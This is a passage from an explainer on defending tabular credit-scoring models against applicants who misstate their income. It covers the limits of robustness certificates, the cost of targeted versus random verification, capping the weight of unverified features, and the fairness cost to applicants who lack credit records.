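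A certificate's guarantee holds only under its assumptions. A certificate that covers only lies about income of up to €3,000 gives no guarantee if the applicant lies by €5,000 or also hides a debt. It also doesn't guarantee that the decision is right, since a model that rejects everybody would receive a certificate for every record.

### Verifying what applicants write

An applicant can no longer change an entry once the bank has confirmed it independently. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* recommends that lenders combine adversarial training with plausibility checks and verification against external sources, especially for influential features. Lending Club verified some applicants' incomes and recorded which ones. The attacks in the study could change those incomes too, so the study probably overstates the risk for verified applicants.

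Verifying every application is expensive, but checking a few at random may not deter anyone. In the earlier formula for an attacker's expected profit, a lie that costs nothing to tell stops being profitable when the probability of being caught reaches g ÷ (g + L), where g is the gain and L the penalty. If an undeserved loan is worth €2,000 to the applicant, the bank has to catch 80% of liars when the penalty is €500, but only 20% when it is €8,000.

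The bank can save money by verifying entries only where a lie could have changed the decision. In the first loan model, an extra €5,000 of income adds 1.0 to the score. If the bank assumes that hardly anyone overstates their income by more than €5,000, it needs no payslip from an applicant who scores +1.5, because she would pass even with €5,000 less. An applicant who scores +0.6 would fail with €5,000 less, so the bank asks for proof.

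Suppose the bank accepts 4,000 applicants, of whom 600 score below +1.0. At €20 per payslip, checking those 600 costs €12,000, compared with €80,000 for all 4,000. An applicant who knows the rule could tell a bigger lie to get above +1.0, so the bank would still need to check some of the others at random.

The burden falls mainly on honest people who only just qualify. They wait longer and have to find documents, and some may give up. Someone who is self-employed or paid in cash may earn exactly what she says but have no payslip to prove it.

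### Giving less weight to unverified entries

If the bank can't verify an entry, it can leave that entry out of the classifier's inputs. The loss in accuracy depends on how well the other features predict the outcome. In the cost-based experiments described earlier, deleting every feature the attacker could change barely reduced accuracy on the Twitter data, but lowered it by seven percentage points on IEEE-CIS.

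The bank can also limit how much an unverified entry counts. In the first loan model, an income of €45,000 contributes +2.0 points. The bank could cap this contribution at +0.5 unless the applicant sends a payslip. A false income would then gain her at most half a point above the average applicant, while an honest high earner could still get full credit by proving their income. People who qualify without the extra points wouldn't have to send anything.

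Adversarial training can have a similar effect. In a linear model, it penalises large weights. If the permitted change is zero for verified features, the penalty applies only to the unverified ones, so the model tends to rely more on the verified features.

For loans, the verified features often come from a credit bureau. According to Federal Reserve figures cited in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, credit bureaus have no record or no score for about 11% of US adults, and Black and Hispanic communities are disproportionately affected. Stated income may be the best evidence these applicants can offer. A model that gives it less weight is harder to fool, but it will also reject some who would have repaid.
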